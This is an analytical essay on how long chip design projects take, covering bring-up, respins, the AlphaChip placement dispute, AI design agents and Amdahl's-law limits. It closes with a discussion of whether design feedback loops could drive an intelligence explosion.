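Engineers begin bring-up by checking the power supply and the clocks. They then run small test programs, start the firmware, and load the operating system and real applications. They repeat much of this at different voltages and temperatures. *Between Spark and Silicon* separates this work from production testing, which checks each chip for manufacturing defects, and from reliability tests, which stress chips for long periods. A chip can pass its production test and still have a design fault, because every copy has the same fault.

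Finding a design fault in a finished chip is slow because engineers can see little of what happens inside it. In a simulation they can inspect any signal in any clock cycle, but a real chip has millions or billions of internal signals and far fewer pins. Before tape-out, designers therefore add circuits that make some of these signals visible. They can connect the registers into long chains, which lets engineers stop the clock and shift out the values stored at that moment. They can also add a small memory that records a few chosen signals while the chip runs.

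Suppose this memory holds 4,096 cycles, which is about 4 microseconds at 1 GHz. If a program crashes one millisecond after the original error, the recording at the time of the crash starts too late to show the error. The engineers have to run the program again and record an earlier moment. They need about eight runs to find the right 4 microseconds if they halve the interval each time. If the crash happens once every six hours, that takes two days, provided that it happens the same way every time and they chose the right signals to record.

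Some faults appear only at this stage because a real chip runs far more cycles than a simulation. At 1 GHz it runs 3.6 trillion cycles in its first hour, while IBM's simulations needed a weekend and hundreds of workstations to run a billion cycles. Real software also exposes conflicts between parts that passed their checks separately.

### Full respins and metal-only changes

When engineers find a fault, they first look for a workaround, such as changing the firmware or switching off a feature. If that fails, they order a respin.

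The factory makes the transistors first and then the metal layers that connect them. If engineers can correct a fault by reconnecting existing gates, they need new masks only for the metal layers that change. Design teams scatter unused gates across the layout for this purpose. The factory can also hold back some wafers after making the transistors, so the corrected chips start partway through the process. A correction that needs a lot of new logic, or different transistors, requires a full respin, which starts again with bare wafers.

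A hypothetical full respin takes 20 weeks: 2 to find the fault, 3 to correct and reverify the design, 13 for masks, wafers and packaging, and 2 to test the new chips. A metal-only change might take 12 weeks, with 2 for the correction, 6 for manufacturing, and the same time as before for finding the fault and testing.

Intel made a change of the second kind in 2011. On 31 January, about three weeks after computers with its new support chip had gone on sale, the company announced that some of the chip's connections to disk drives could degrade over time. Intel stopped shipments and corrected the fault in a metal layer. It had already started making the new version, and expected to deliver the first chips in late February and return to full volume in April. It estimated the cost of repairs and replacements at $700 million.

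AMD lost more time with its first quad-core server processor, launched in September 2007. A rare fault in how the chip handled memory addresses could make the computer hang, so AMD held back most shipments until a corrected version was available in spring 2008, about seven months after launch.

Respins are expensive even without a recall. According to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, a set of masks for a 3-nanometre chip costs tens of millions of dollars, and one respin can make a company lose an entire product cycle.

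### How often the first chips are good enough

In the Siemens EDA survey, first-silicon success means a chip went into production without a respin. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports that 30 to 33 percent of participants achieved it in each edition from 2010 to 2020, except in 2018, when 26 percent did. The rate was 24 percent in 2022. Among IC/ASIC participants, it then fell to 14.4 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2026, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Most of the 2026 participants needed several rounds of manufacture.

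The change in recruitment after 2022 may explain part of the first drop but not the second, because the organisers recruited in the same way in 2024 and 2026. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If the 320 IC/ASIC participants were a random sample and all answered, the margin of error around 5 percent would be about 2.4 percentage points.

A change in the kinds of chips could still have contributed to the decline, since many of the 2026 participants work on processors and AI accelerators. After the 2024 round, Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* argued that there are too few leading-edge designs to account for the decline, but that argument is weaker for a sample in which such designs are common.

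Logic errors remain the leading cause of respins. In 2022 they accounted for about half of the failures, according to SemiWiki, which also reported a sharp rise in analog circuit faults. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that in 2024 the share of logic errors was stable or falling, while faults related to yield, reliability, safety and security became more common. For 2026, Siemens also lists firmware, power, clocking and timing as causes. One respin can have several causes, so a fault that a survey participant names may not have caused the delay alone.

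Foster, who runs the survey, warns against explaining the decline by a single cause such as a shortage of engineers, tight schedules, larger designs or too little automation. The survey does not show that AI accelerators, embedded processors or security requirements lower the success rate. Foster points to interactions between hardware, software and power, and in 2025 he also blamed inexperience at carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that had begun to design their own chips. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much either contributes.

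### Is it worth verifying for longer?

At sign-off, managers weigh the weeks spent before tape-out against the expected delay from a respin. The same comparison applies to verification as a whole.

In the 100-week project, verification takes 35 weeks, so halving it saves 17.5 weeks. If the shorter verification misses a fault and the chip needs another 20-week respin, the project finishes 2.5 weeks later than with the slower verification. If the extra respin changes only the metal layers and takes 12 weeks, the project still finishes 5.5 weeks earlier.

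Halving verification may not cause an extra respin. If each respin takes 20 weeks, halving verification saves time on average as long as it adds fewer than 0.875 respins per project. If time were the only concern, teams should therefore often tape out early. The case is stronger if they expect a respin anyway, as the survey suggests most should, because that respin can also fix any further faults found in the first chips, possibly with no extra delay.

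But this works only if the first chips run well enough for engineers to find the remaining faults. If a fault in the memory controller stops the operating system from starting, engineers can't find the faults that appear only when it runs. They have to correct the controller and wait for new chips before they can find the next fault, so fixing two faults takes two respins. The calculation also leaves out the price of the masks and the sales lost if the company misses a launch date, which can outweigh the weeks saved on average.

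Respins also lower the maximum speedup from automating the work before tape-out. For the 100-week project, that maximum is 4x without a respin. With one 20-week respin, 45 of the 120 weeks come after the first tape-out, and the maximum falls to 2.7x. With two respins, it falls to 2.2x. Faster tools could shorten the redesign in each respin, but the redesign takes only 3 of the 20 weeks.

### Ways to shorten the wait

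Teams can do part of the bring-up before the chip exists by running its software on an emulator or, as SemiWiki describes, on a prototype built from FPGAs. An emulator running at a million cycles per second takes about 17 minutes to run a billion cycles, which is slow compared with a real chip but fast enough to start an operating system. Suppose 8 of the 13 weeks of bring-up are software work that the team can do on an emulator during fabrication. The project then takes 92 weeks instead of 100 because the stages overlap, although none of them is faster.

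An FPGA prototype has different wires and timing from the final chip, so it can't reveal faults that depend on them. Some companies sell the product on an FPGA instead of fabricating a custom chip. They can then correct many faults by loading a new configuration, but the product is usually slower and uses more power.

Shuttle runs let several customers share a wafer and the cost of its masks. TechPowerUp reported that TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer, was preparing such a service for its 2-nanometre process before mass production began. A team can use a shuttle to test a risky block, such as a new analog circuit, before the rest of the design is finished. Shuttle wafers take as long to make as any others, and a team that misses the deadline has to wait for the next run.

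A customer can also pay for priority. In the queueing example, an urgent lot that goes to the front of every queue waits only for the machine to finish its current job, so it would take about 5 weeks instead of 12. This works for only a few lots at a time, since each one delays the others.

Rapidus wants to speed up all its production by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches, and by packaging chips in the same plant. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* points out that some machines then handle fewer wafers per hour, which raises costs and could lengthen production times.

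Faster computing does less to shorten fabrication. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites a 40- to 60-fold speedup in some of the calculations needed to prepare masks, but this doesn't change the time spent on the factory floor. Yeganeh and colleagues trained software to choose the next lot for each free machine, and it raised throughput and utilisation in simulations based on real factory conditions. Higher throughput means more wafers per week, but each wafer may still take as long.

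Even a large cut in fabrication time has a limited effect on the whole project. Ishimaru, of Rapidus, estimates that a specialised chip takes about three years (156 weeks) from concept to shipment. Cutting fabrication from 120 days to 50 would save 10 weeks, a speedup of 1.07. If the three years include three rounds of manufacture, it would save 30 weeks, a speedup of 1.24. Avoiding one 20-week respin would save as much time as speeding up two of those rounds, and would also save the cost of new masks.

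## How far do stage speedups from machine learning shorten whole projects?

Machine learning has had its best-known success in chip layout, where software can score its own attempts. Google's AlphaChip places the large components of a block. Google says it does in hours what takes engineers weeks or months. Researchers have disputed this claim since 2022, and much of the dispute is about how long engineers take.

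### How AlphaChip places a block

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and arithmetic units. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components (mostly memories), along with many more small logic gates. The positions of the macros largely determine how long the wires are. A designer spends months proposing layouts, waiting up to 72 hours for commercial tools to evaluate each one, and revising them, according to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021).

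AlphaChip treats placement as a game on a grid. A neural network reads the netlist, the positions of the macros already on the grid and the size of the next macro, and gives each grid cell a probability. A mask excludes cells that are blocked or would become too dense. The program picks a cell, places the macro there and continues with the next one. After the last macro, a simpler method that treats wires like springs positions clusters of small gates. Only then does the program compute a score:

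score = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Congestion is an estimate of how crowded the wiring will be, and density is how tightly the components are packed. The program adjusts the network to make high-scoring choices more likely, then starts again with an empty grid. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards it gets for its own attempts. The program needs many attempts because it gets no reward until a layout is complete. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also identifies this delayed reward as a weakness.

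Google first trains the network on other blocks so that it needs fewer attempts on a new one. For the main results in the 2021 paper, this pre-training took 48 hours on 20 blocks. AlphaChip then spent up to six hours on each of five test blocks from the TPU, Google's AI chip. The paper reports layouts as good as the engineers' or better. One block used 12 percent less power than in the engineers' layout, and the other four used between 4 percent less and 2 percent more.

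The six hours cover only macro placement. A commercial tool then places the small gates, and engineers still have to complete the power supply, the clock wiring and timing closure.

### How long do engineers take?

Google's accounts differ on how long the human layouts used for comparison took. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first version of the paper, says a production team spent several weeks on them, while the 2021 version says months. Igor Markov, who has long worked on placement algorithms, objects in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that Google never broke down the time saved by stage. He notes that the engineers' time might include idle periods or changes to the chip's function. Markov also thinks leaving out pre-training is misleading. Including it would raise the total from 6 hours to 54 if a company used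 the trained network on only one block. Spread over 25 blocks, pre-training would add less than two hours to each.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested AlphaChip on public designs and found that older methods did better. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) replied that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training, used a twentieth as many processes to collect attempts and half as many graphics processors, stopped the training too early, and tested on outdated manufacturing processes. Pre-training matters a lot, according to Google's own data. On one open-source processor, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six.

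The group has since repeated its study in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; current text from late 2025). The new study used the pre-trained network that Google had released, ten times as many data-collecting processes as before and twice the suggested amount of training. It also added a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. Its main comparison covers nine cases, with three designs in each of three manufacturing processes.

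A commercial placer from Cadence produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine cases. On one processor, its wiring was 34 percent shorter than AlphaChip's. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. It gave shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven cases, though AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations in six. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs.

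AlphaChip was also slow in these tests. For a four-core processor in a 45-nanometre process, it took 64 hours, while simulated annealing took 11 hours and Cadence's placer took 20 minutes. The experts needed less than 12 hours for each design. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaChip because Cheng and colleagues doubled the training and estimate that their machines ran it 2.6 times slower than Google's recommended setup would have. Correcting for both gives about 12 hours, which is still no faster than the experts.

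The score that AlphaChip optimises may be part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 good layouts of one processor by this score and by the final measurements. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between the rankings was 0.40 for wirelength but only 0.05 for the worst timing violation. AlphaChip can therefore improve its score without making the slowest path any faster.

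Goldie and colleagues also consider it unfair to compare their method with commercial software released years later. But on one design, the 2019 version of Cadence's placer did about as well as the newer one. Google says that in a blind internal test in May 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties, but licence terms prevent it from publishing the comparison.

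Both sides have interests in the outcome. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and Kahng helped develop one of the rival placers. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which designs chips with AI. *Nature* added a warning note to the 2021 paper in 2023 and removed it a year later, when it published an addendum by the authors.

The public tests are good evidence that AlphaChip has no general advantage over other software, but they do not cover Google's own chips, which outsiders cannot test. Google's TPU team used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the chip it taped out in August 2020, 15 in September 2021 and 25 in October 2022, so it evidently found them good enough to manufacture.

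### What faster placement saves

In the invented 100-week project, physical design takes 15 weeks. Suppose that engineers place all the blocks at the same time, that this work is on the critical path, and that AlphaChip's layouts need no further revision. The table shows how much time six-hour placement would then save under three assumptions about how long engineers take.

| Engineers' time for placement | Stage speedup | End-to-end speedup |
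|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, as for Cheng and colleagues' experts | 2 | 1.0004 |
| 3 weeks, close to the 2020 preprint | 84 | 1.03 |
| 8 weeks, close to the 2021 paper | 224 | 1.09 |

The longer the engineers take, the larger the stage speedup and the automated share. But even if Google's largest claim is right, the project finishes only about 8 weeks sooner.

The saving is smaller if the layouts still need several rounds of evaluation. If a designer needs ten rounds, each with two days of placement and three days of evaluation by the commercial tools, the work takes 50 days. If AlphaChip cuts placement to six hours but the team still needs ten rounds, the work takes 32.5 days, a speedup of 1.5. If AlphaChip's first layout is good enough, the work takes 3.25 days, a speedup of 15. The number of rounds therefore matters more than the faster placement, and Google has not published that number.

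Google hasn't published project schedules either. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says the system has accelerated the TPU design cycle but doesn't give the number of weeks saved. The three tape-outs listed above came at 13-month intervals, although AlphaChip placed more blocks in each successive chip. These intervals are weak evidence about project length, since a company can work on several generations at once and usually times its chips to suit its product plans.

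### Software that chooses tool settings

Commercial layout tools have many settings, such as how hard to optimise for speed or how much space to leave between gates. Eight settings with four values each give 65,536 combinations. If one run takes 12 hours, nobody can try them all. Engineers traditionally chose a few combinations from experience.

Machine-learning tools now make this choice. They run the layout tool with several combinations, measure power, speed and area, and use the results to pick the next combinations. They can also learn from earlier projects. Wong and colleagues say one such tool, Synopsys's DSO.ai, followed similar efforts inside many chip companies. They think this kind of search suits AI because software can easily score the results.

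Suppose an engineer starts one 12-hour run each evening and finds a good combination after 20 working days. Software that does ten runs at a time, day and night, completes the same 20 runs in one day. This would shorten the 100-week project by just under four weeks, a speedup of 1.04. The team might instead let the software search for the full four weeks. It would then complete more than 500 runs and probably produce a better chip, but the project would not finish any earlier.

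Vendors have published little evidence of which of these happens. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Cadence and Synopsys announced in 2023 and 2024 that companies had completed hundreds of designs with their AI-enhanced tools. This shows that engineers find the tools useful, but not how long the same designs would have taken without them. The chip company MediaTek has extended AlphaChip for its own use, and Google DeepMind says this speeds up development but does not say by how much.

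These tools also leave much of the work to people. Engineers set the targets and constraints, configure the sequence of tools, and decide what to do if no combination works.

### Agents that write RTL and debug

The newer tools use language models. An assistant suggests RTL or test code to an engineer. An agent also runs the simulator, reads the errors, changes the code and tries again. Agents can therefore work on RTL and verification, which together take 45 of the 100 weeks in the hypothetical project.

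*Between Spark and Silicon* collects several 2026 claims of large gains from chip design tools. In February, Cadence announced a productivity gain of up to 10 times on selected design and verification tasks. In June, it described an RTL validation loop that had shrunk from five weeks to under a day. In July, Synopsys reported reaching validated RTL up to 50 times faster in a demonstration. All three figures come from companies that sell the tools, and each covers one task or a selected group of tasks.

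The table applies these figures to the 100-week project. The second and third rows are deliberately generous, because they extend the vendors' best results to all RTL and verification work.

| Assumption | New total (weeks) | End-to-end speedup |
|---|---|---|
| One five-week loop takes a day | 95.2 | 1.05 |
| All RTL and verification 10 times faster | 59.5 | 1.68 |
| All RTL and verification 50 times faster | 55.9 | 1.79 |
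| Half of RTL and verification 10 times faster | 79.8 | 1.25 |

Raising the speedup from 10 times to 50 times saves less than four more weeks. It matters much more whether the tool speeds up all of the work or only half of it, and the vendors' figures don't show how much of a project the selected tasks make up.

In March 2026, before the two later announcements, Zalcberg gave a practitioner's view of these tools in *AI tools*. He thought assistants were already useful for scripts, small blocks and limited changes to RTL, and that AI debugging showed promising results. He considered complete RTL generation and autonomous agents overhyped, with a wide gap between demonstrations and production.

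Zalcberg attributes the lag behind software partly to a lack of training data. GitHub, the largest public site for code, has more than 518 million repositories, but fewer than 7,000 are tagged with the main RTL languages. Slow feedback is another reason. An agent that needs 20 attempts finishes in 20 minutes if each test takes a minute, but in ten days if each simulation takes 12 hours. A model that writes code faster hardly shortens those ten days, but one that needs only five attempts cuts them to two and a half.

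### What benchmarks add

Independent benchmarks give every model the same tasks and checks, so their results are easier to compare than vendors' figures. *Between Spark and Silicon* describes how their scope has grown. Early ones tested whether a short piece of RTL written by a model behaved like a reference. CVDP (2025) covers a wider range of design and verification problems. HWE-Bench (2026) gives agents real bugs to repair in existing hardware projects. CLOSER-Bench (2026) goes from specification through RTL to physical design and limits the resources an agent can use. According to Wang, agents still have difficulty integrating parts and using feedback from tools in the repair and multi-stage tasks.

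An agent's benchmark score affects the speedup it provides but does not measure it directly. Suppose an engineer needs eight hours to repair a bug. An agent proposes a repair in half an hour, the engineer spends an hour checking it, and if it is wrong, the engineer repairs the bug by hand. If the agent succeeds 50 percent of the time, the average repair takes 5.5 hours, a speedup of 1.5. At 90 percent, it takes 2.3 hours, a speedup of 3.5. If the agent took no time but still succeeded 50 percent of the time, the speedup would be 1.6.

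This calculation assumes that the engineer notices every wrong repair. A benchmark checks repairs with a hidden test, but engineers on a real project may have to write the test first. Benchmarks also mostly use separate tasks, whereas an engineer may have to maintain a repair through a year of later changes. Wang points out that no existing benchmark measures long-term productivity or the delivery of working chips.

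### From specification to silicon

Some developers want agents to take a design all the way to a finished layout file, as in *Design Conductor*. Producing this file shows that an agent can connect the stages, but a chip made from it could still fail during bring-up.

The startup Architect Labs recently claimed to have designed a chip almost entirely with AI, which it called an industry first. Tom's Hardware reports the claim but doubts that machines can design machines today, saying that people still define the architecture and make the basic decisions about what a chip does. To judge such a claim, readers would need to know who wrote the specification and the tests, how much of the RTL came from earlier designs, how often engineers intervened, and whether the manufactured chip worked.

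*Between Spark and Silicon* distinguishes between possible end points for an agent's work: RTL that passes its tests, a reusable block that meets its requirements in every permitted configuration, a design that passes sign-off, and a manufactured chip that runs its intended software. An agent that reaches the first may still be far from the last. Wang concludes that the results so far justify trials of limited end-to-end design, but don't justify expecting agents to work unattended on any project.

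Most companies use AI for separate tasks. In the 2026 Siemens EDA survey, 82.8 percent of the 604 participants (about 500) said they used AI in verification beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0 percent (about 54) called it broadly integrated. The survey's definition of AI included older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8 percent does not measure the use of language-model agents.

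Participants most often reported better productivity and faster debugging as benefits. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust in the results, rather than cost. A fast AI tool may save little time if an engineer has to move files in and out of it by hand and then recheck its output.

Verification still takes about half of project time, but AI could have helped even so. The share would stay the same if verification and all other work sped up by the same factor, and it could also stay the same if teams used the time they saved to run more tests. Comparing similar projects with and without AI would be more informative.

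### Wang's scenarios for a whole chip

*Between Spark and Silicon* estimates what AI might do for whole projects between about 2027 and 2031. Wang uses the many-stage form of Amdahl's law and adds some time for managing the evidence that the design is acceptable. The most optimistic scenario for a custom chip looks like this, with the original project set to 100 units of time:

| Stage | Original time | Stage speedup | New time | Share of new total |
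|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 15 | 8 | 1.9 | 4% |
| Verification and debugging | 35 | 4 | 8.8 | 18% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20 | 1.75 | 11.4 | 23% |
| Manufacture and production test | 20 | 1.1 | 18.2 | 36% |
| Testing and qualification of finished chips | 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 13% |
| Managing evidence | 0 | – | 3.0 | 6% |
| **Total** | **100** | **2.0** | **49.9** | **100%** |

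The project runs twice as fast, although specification and RTL take only an eighth of their original time. Manufacture's share of the project's time grows from a fifth to more than a third. If specification and RTL took no time, the end-to-end speedup would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1. Raising the speedup of the physical checks from 1.75 to 4 would bring it to 2.3. If design and verification were instant and nothing else changed, the end-to-end speedup would be 2.5.

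Wang's central scenario has smaller stage speedups, of 4 for specification and RTL and 2 for verification, and makes the whole project 1.47 times as fast. The conservative scenario gives 1.16. The results are higher for products that don't need a factory. From the conservative scenario up, they are 1.27, 1.83 and 3.00 for a reusable block, and 1.22, 1.69 and 2.69 for an FPGA system.

Wang made up the time shares and stage speedups to show how the result depends on them, and assigned no probabilities to the scenarios, so they are not forecasts. Verification could also take much longer than the 8.8 units in the table if companies use faster tools to design more complex chips.

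Wang suggests that avoiding respins may matter more than speeding up any single stage, but has no evidence on how often AI tools prevent them. If the original project takes 100 weeks plus a 20-week respin, the total is 120 weeks. In the optimistic scenario, the new project takes 49.9 weeks without a respin, a speedup of 2.4. If it still needs a 20-week respin, the speedup is 1.7.

### Has anyone measured a whole project?

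No public study seems to have measured a complete chip schedule before and after a team adopted AI tools. *Between Spark and Silicon* states that none of the vendor figures it reviews is such a measurement. The evidence was already thin for earlier methods such as agile chip design, which uses short cycles of revision. Wang cites a 2023 review by Rautakoura and Hämäläinen that found little quantitative support for the method's claimed improvements. Companies may have better data that they keep confidential.

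Such a study would be difficult because a company rarely designs the same chip twice, and a second attempt would benefit from the first. Older projects also differ from new ones in more than their tools. The company could instead assign AI tools at random to many smaller tasks, but then it would have to work out which of them delayed the project.

Wang therefore proposes to start with single changes to a design and measure the time from a request until the company accepts the result, keeping the requirements the same and counting failed attempts. Suppose an agent completes eight of ten changes in two days each and has not finished the other two when the 20-day limit expires. Its average is two days over the successes but 5.6 days over all ten, if each unfinished change counts as 20 days. Engineers who complete all ten in five days each are faster on average, although the agent looks 2.5 times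 as fast when only its successes are counted.

Any estimate of time saved also has to include setup. If a company spends 30 days connecting an agent to its tools and saves half a day on each change, it needs 60 changes to break even. A demonstration with a single change would not show this. Wang also recommends reporting how much computing and human attention and how many software licences each method used, because a team can often finish sooner by using more of them.

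### Better chips and more chips

Many of the gains that companies report for AI tools are improvements in the chip, such as shorter wires or lower power. The end-to-end speedup doesn't measure these directly because it compares the time taken to reach an accepted result. If the accepted result is better than before, the old and new times are not comparable.

One solution is to compare times at equal quality. Suppose a team with a new layout tool takes the usual 100 weeks but produces a chip that uses 10 percent less power. If the old tools would have needed 108 weeks to reach the same power, the speedup for the better chip is 1.08. If the new tool could have matched the old chip in 96 weeks, the speedup for the old chip is 1.04. A company that would have sold the old chip anyway could save four weeks, not eight.

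Sometimes machine learning produces a better chip than the old tools could have produced in any amount of time. The improvement then can't be converted into weeks saved, so it is clearer to report it separately. It may still be valuable. For example, a data centre limited by its power supply can run about 11 percent more chips if each uses 10 percent less power. But this gain benefits the chips' users and does not shorten the design project.

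Faster design could also lead to more chips. Ricursive Intelligence (2026) has raised $300 million to speed up semiconductor development with AI. In Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Goldie says that a company has to be very selective when a design takes six months to two years, but could make custom chips for all kinds of uses if a design took a week. Ricursive is aiming for one-week designs but has not shown that it can produce them. In the 100-week project, one week of design would still leave 25 weeks of fabrication and bring-up, for an end-to-end speedup of 3.8. A company could then start a new chip every week and have 26 in progress at once, but each would take half a year.

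## Does the bound explain steady rather than accelerating progress in computing?

For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip* counts 4,500 transistors in Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 and 4.5 billion in its densest server processors by the mid-2010s, which is about 20 doublings in roughly 40 years. Engineers design each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous one, so each generation should speed up the design of the next. Yet the doubling time did not keep shrinking.

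Faster computers speed up only part of the design work, so Amdahl's law limits how much they can speed up the whole. This limit may explain why progress did not accelerate indefinitely, but it does not fully explain why the doubling time stayed the same.

### How long would each generation take?

Suppose the first design cycle takes 24 months and each generation doubles computer speed. Simulation and layout runs take 12 of those months. Human decisions, meetings and fabrication take the other 12, and faster computers don't shorten them. In the second cycle, the runs take 6 months and the whole cycle takes 18. Cycle *n* takes 12 + 12/2ⁿ⁻¹ months.

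The table compares this with two other assumptions. In one, the whole cycle speeds up with the computers. In the other, only half of it does, but each new chip takes twice as much computing to design as the last.

| Cycle | Half of the cycle speeds up | The whole cycle speeds up | Half speeds up, but computing work doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 18 | 12 | 24 |
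| 3 | 15 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 12.75 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Limit | 12 | 0 | 24 |

If half of the cycle speeds up, the rate of new generations approaches twice its original value, which is Amdahl's limit for an automated share of one half. The acceleration would still be easy to see, because engineers would finish eight generations in the first ten years instead of five, making computers 256 times as fast instead of 32 times. If computing took only 10 percent of the original cycle, the cycle would shrink from 24 months to no less than 21.6, which few people would notice.

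If the whole 24-month cycle kept speeding up at the same rate, any number of cycles would fit within 48 months. Progress would accelerate until it reached physical limits within those four years. Any fixed delay prevents this. If fabrication still took 3 months while the other 21 months kept shrinking, the cycle would approach 3 months, and generations would eventually arrive nearly eight times as often as at first.

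The design cycle stays the same length only if the design work keeps growing. *The Curve of Capability*, a forum essay on what extra computing power achieves, assumes that designing each generation of computers in a given time takes twice the computing power needed for the last. Chip companies did use much of their productivity gain to design larger chips, but the ITRS estimates of the growth in design work measure engineers' work, not computing time.

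### Using computers and running on them

In late 2008, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI that improves itself could cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability in which each improvement speeds up the next. Yudkowsky expected one, and Hanson doubted it. Some readers argued that Moore's law was already a feedback loop of this kind because chip engineers use computers.

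Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, tested that claim with a thought experiment. Suppose Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time for chips would change from 18 months to 19 with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones. He thought the feedback was weak because computing power was not the bottleneck in Intel's research.

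The guesses of a 17-month cycle with faster computers and a 19-month cycle with slower ones are inconsistent if the design work stays the same. Ten years of doubling every 18 months makes computers about 100 times as fast. If this shortens the cycle from 18 months to 17, computing must have taken about one month. Computers 100 times slower would then need about 100 months for the same work, and the cycle would take almost ten years. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together, which he expected to cost only a small fraction of its income.

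Jed, a former Intel employee, disagreed in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He had spent two years in process engineering, which develops the manufacturing steps, and reported that progress there often depended on how fast people could run and revise simulations. He said more computers were a poor substitute for faster ones because few people could write software that divided the work well. He guessed that the same designers could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future.

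A hundredfold speedup is possible only if the work that faster computers don't speed up takes less than 1 percent of the cycle. That is hard to believe when verification engineers spend more than a third of their time debugging. Jed also expected much of the physical experimentation behind new manufacturing processes to continue at its old pace. Since the process limits the number of transistors, he thought Intel would have used the extra computing power for more radical designs rather than hundreds of quick revisions of the same chip. He recalled that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. This is one person's recollection, but it favors the growing-work explanation over Yudkowsky's weak-feedback explanation.

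Yudkowsky then asked whether Moore's law should slow down, because the speed of a single processor core had stopped rising. Jed replied that programmers had learned to spread many computations over dozens of cores with little loss, so Intel's simulations could keep getting faster. Another commenter objected that the doubling time would stay constant only if parallel software improved at just the right rate. Progress would falter if the software improved too slowly and speed up if it improved quickly, because Intel could then buy more computers.

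Yudkowsky contrasted engineers who use computers with engineers who run on them. He imagined the researchers as software on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, then 4.5, and the total approaches 36 months. In his equation, *y* is the time the researchers have experienced and *t* is ordinary time. If computer speed grows as e^*y*, then

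d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

and *y* becomes infinite at the finite time *C*. The equation lets researchers benefit from each small improvement at once, so progress runs away sooner than in the step-by-step version, after about 26 months instead of 36. Giving these researchers chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast, whereas he expected the sealed computers from 2018 to make little difference to Intel.

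Yudkowsky called this scenario unrealistic. It also has no fixed delay, because he assumed that robots and sensors would speed up along with the researchers. Hanson objected in the comments that growth need not accelerate when several things help each other grow, and that the model left out elements of even the simplest standard models of economic growth. His objection also applies to the chip industry, because a new chip needs engineers, factories and customers as well as computers, and faster computers do not increase the supply of the others at the same rate.

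### Naam and Chollet on bottlenecks

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam uses Intel as his main example against an intelligence explosion. He points out that the company combines tens of thousands of people with probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. This work helped drive Moore's law, but the time between doublings seems to have stayed roughly constant. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* extends the argument to other technologies, where computers already do essential calculations that no human could, yet growth has continued without an explosion.

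Naam argues that progress stays steady because design gets harder faster than designers improve. If the effort of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its ability, an AI twice as capable as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40 percent more capable than itself. That successor could manage only another 19 percent, and all the gains together would at most double the first AI's ability.

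In the calculation, each generation gets the same amount of time and no additional help, and progress levels off. Chips kept doubling for decades, but Intel could also add staff and computers. The history is therefore consistent with a steep rise in difficulty that the industry's growing effort kept up with.

Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes another form of diminishing returns on its blog. Each doubling of computing power improves a chess program by a roughly constant amount. If machine intelligence likewise grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows like *T* log *T* over time *T*, barely faster than a straight line. Neither version describes transistor counts well, but those counts do not measure intelligence.

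François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a more general argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote that even if one part of a system can improve itself, other parts will become bottlenecks, so progress in practice is linear or levels off. In 2012, he had argued in "The Singularity is not coming" that science advances linearly even though the number of scientists and engineers grows exponentially. He repeated the bottleneck argument in an interview, "Scientific Progress is Not Exponential", but agreed that people can speed up any problem-solving process.

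Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He objected that the world economy has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. A limit can also be very high, so its existence does not show that progress will be slow.

The chip industry's history supports each view to some extent. After engineers automated logic synthesis, wire delays became a bottleneck, as Chollet would expect, but they then found a way around much of the problem. Transistor counts grew exponentially, not linearly. But every solution took work, which may be why removing bottlenecks kept the doubling time from growing but didn't shorten it much.

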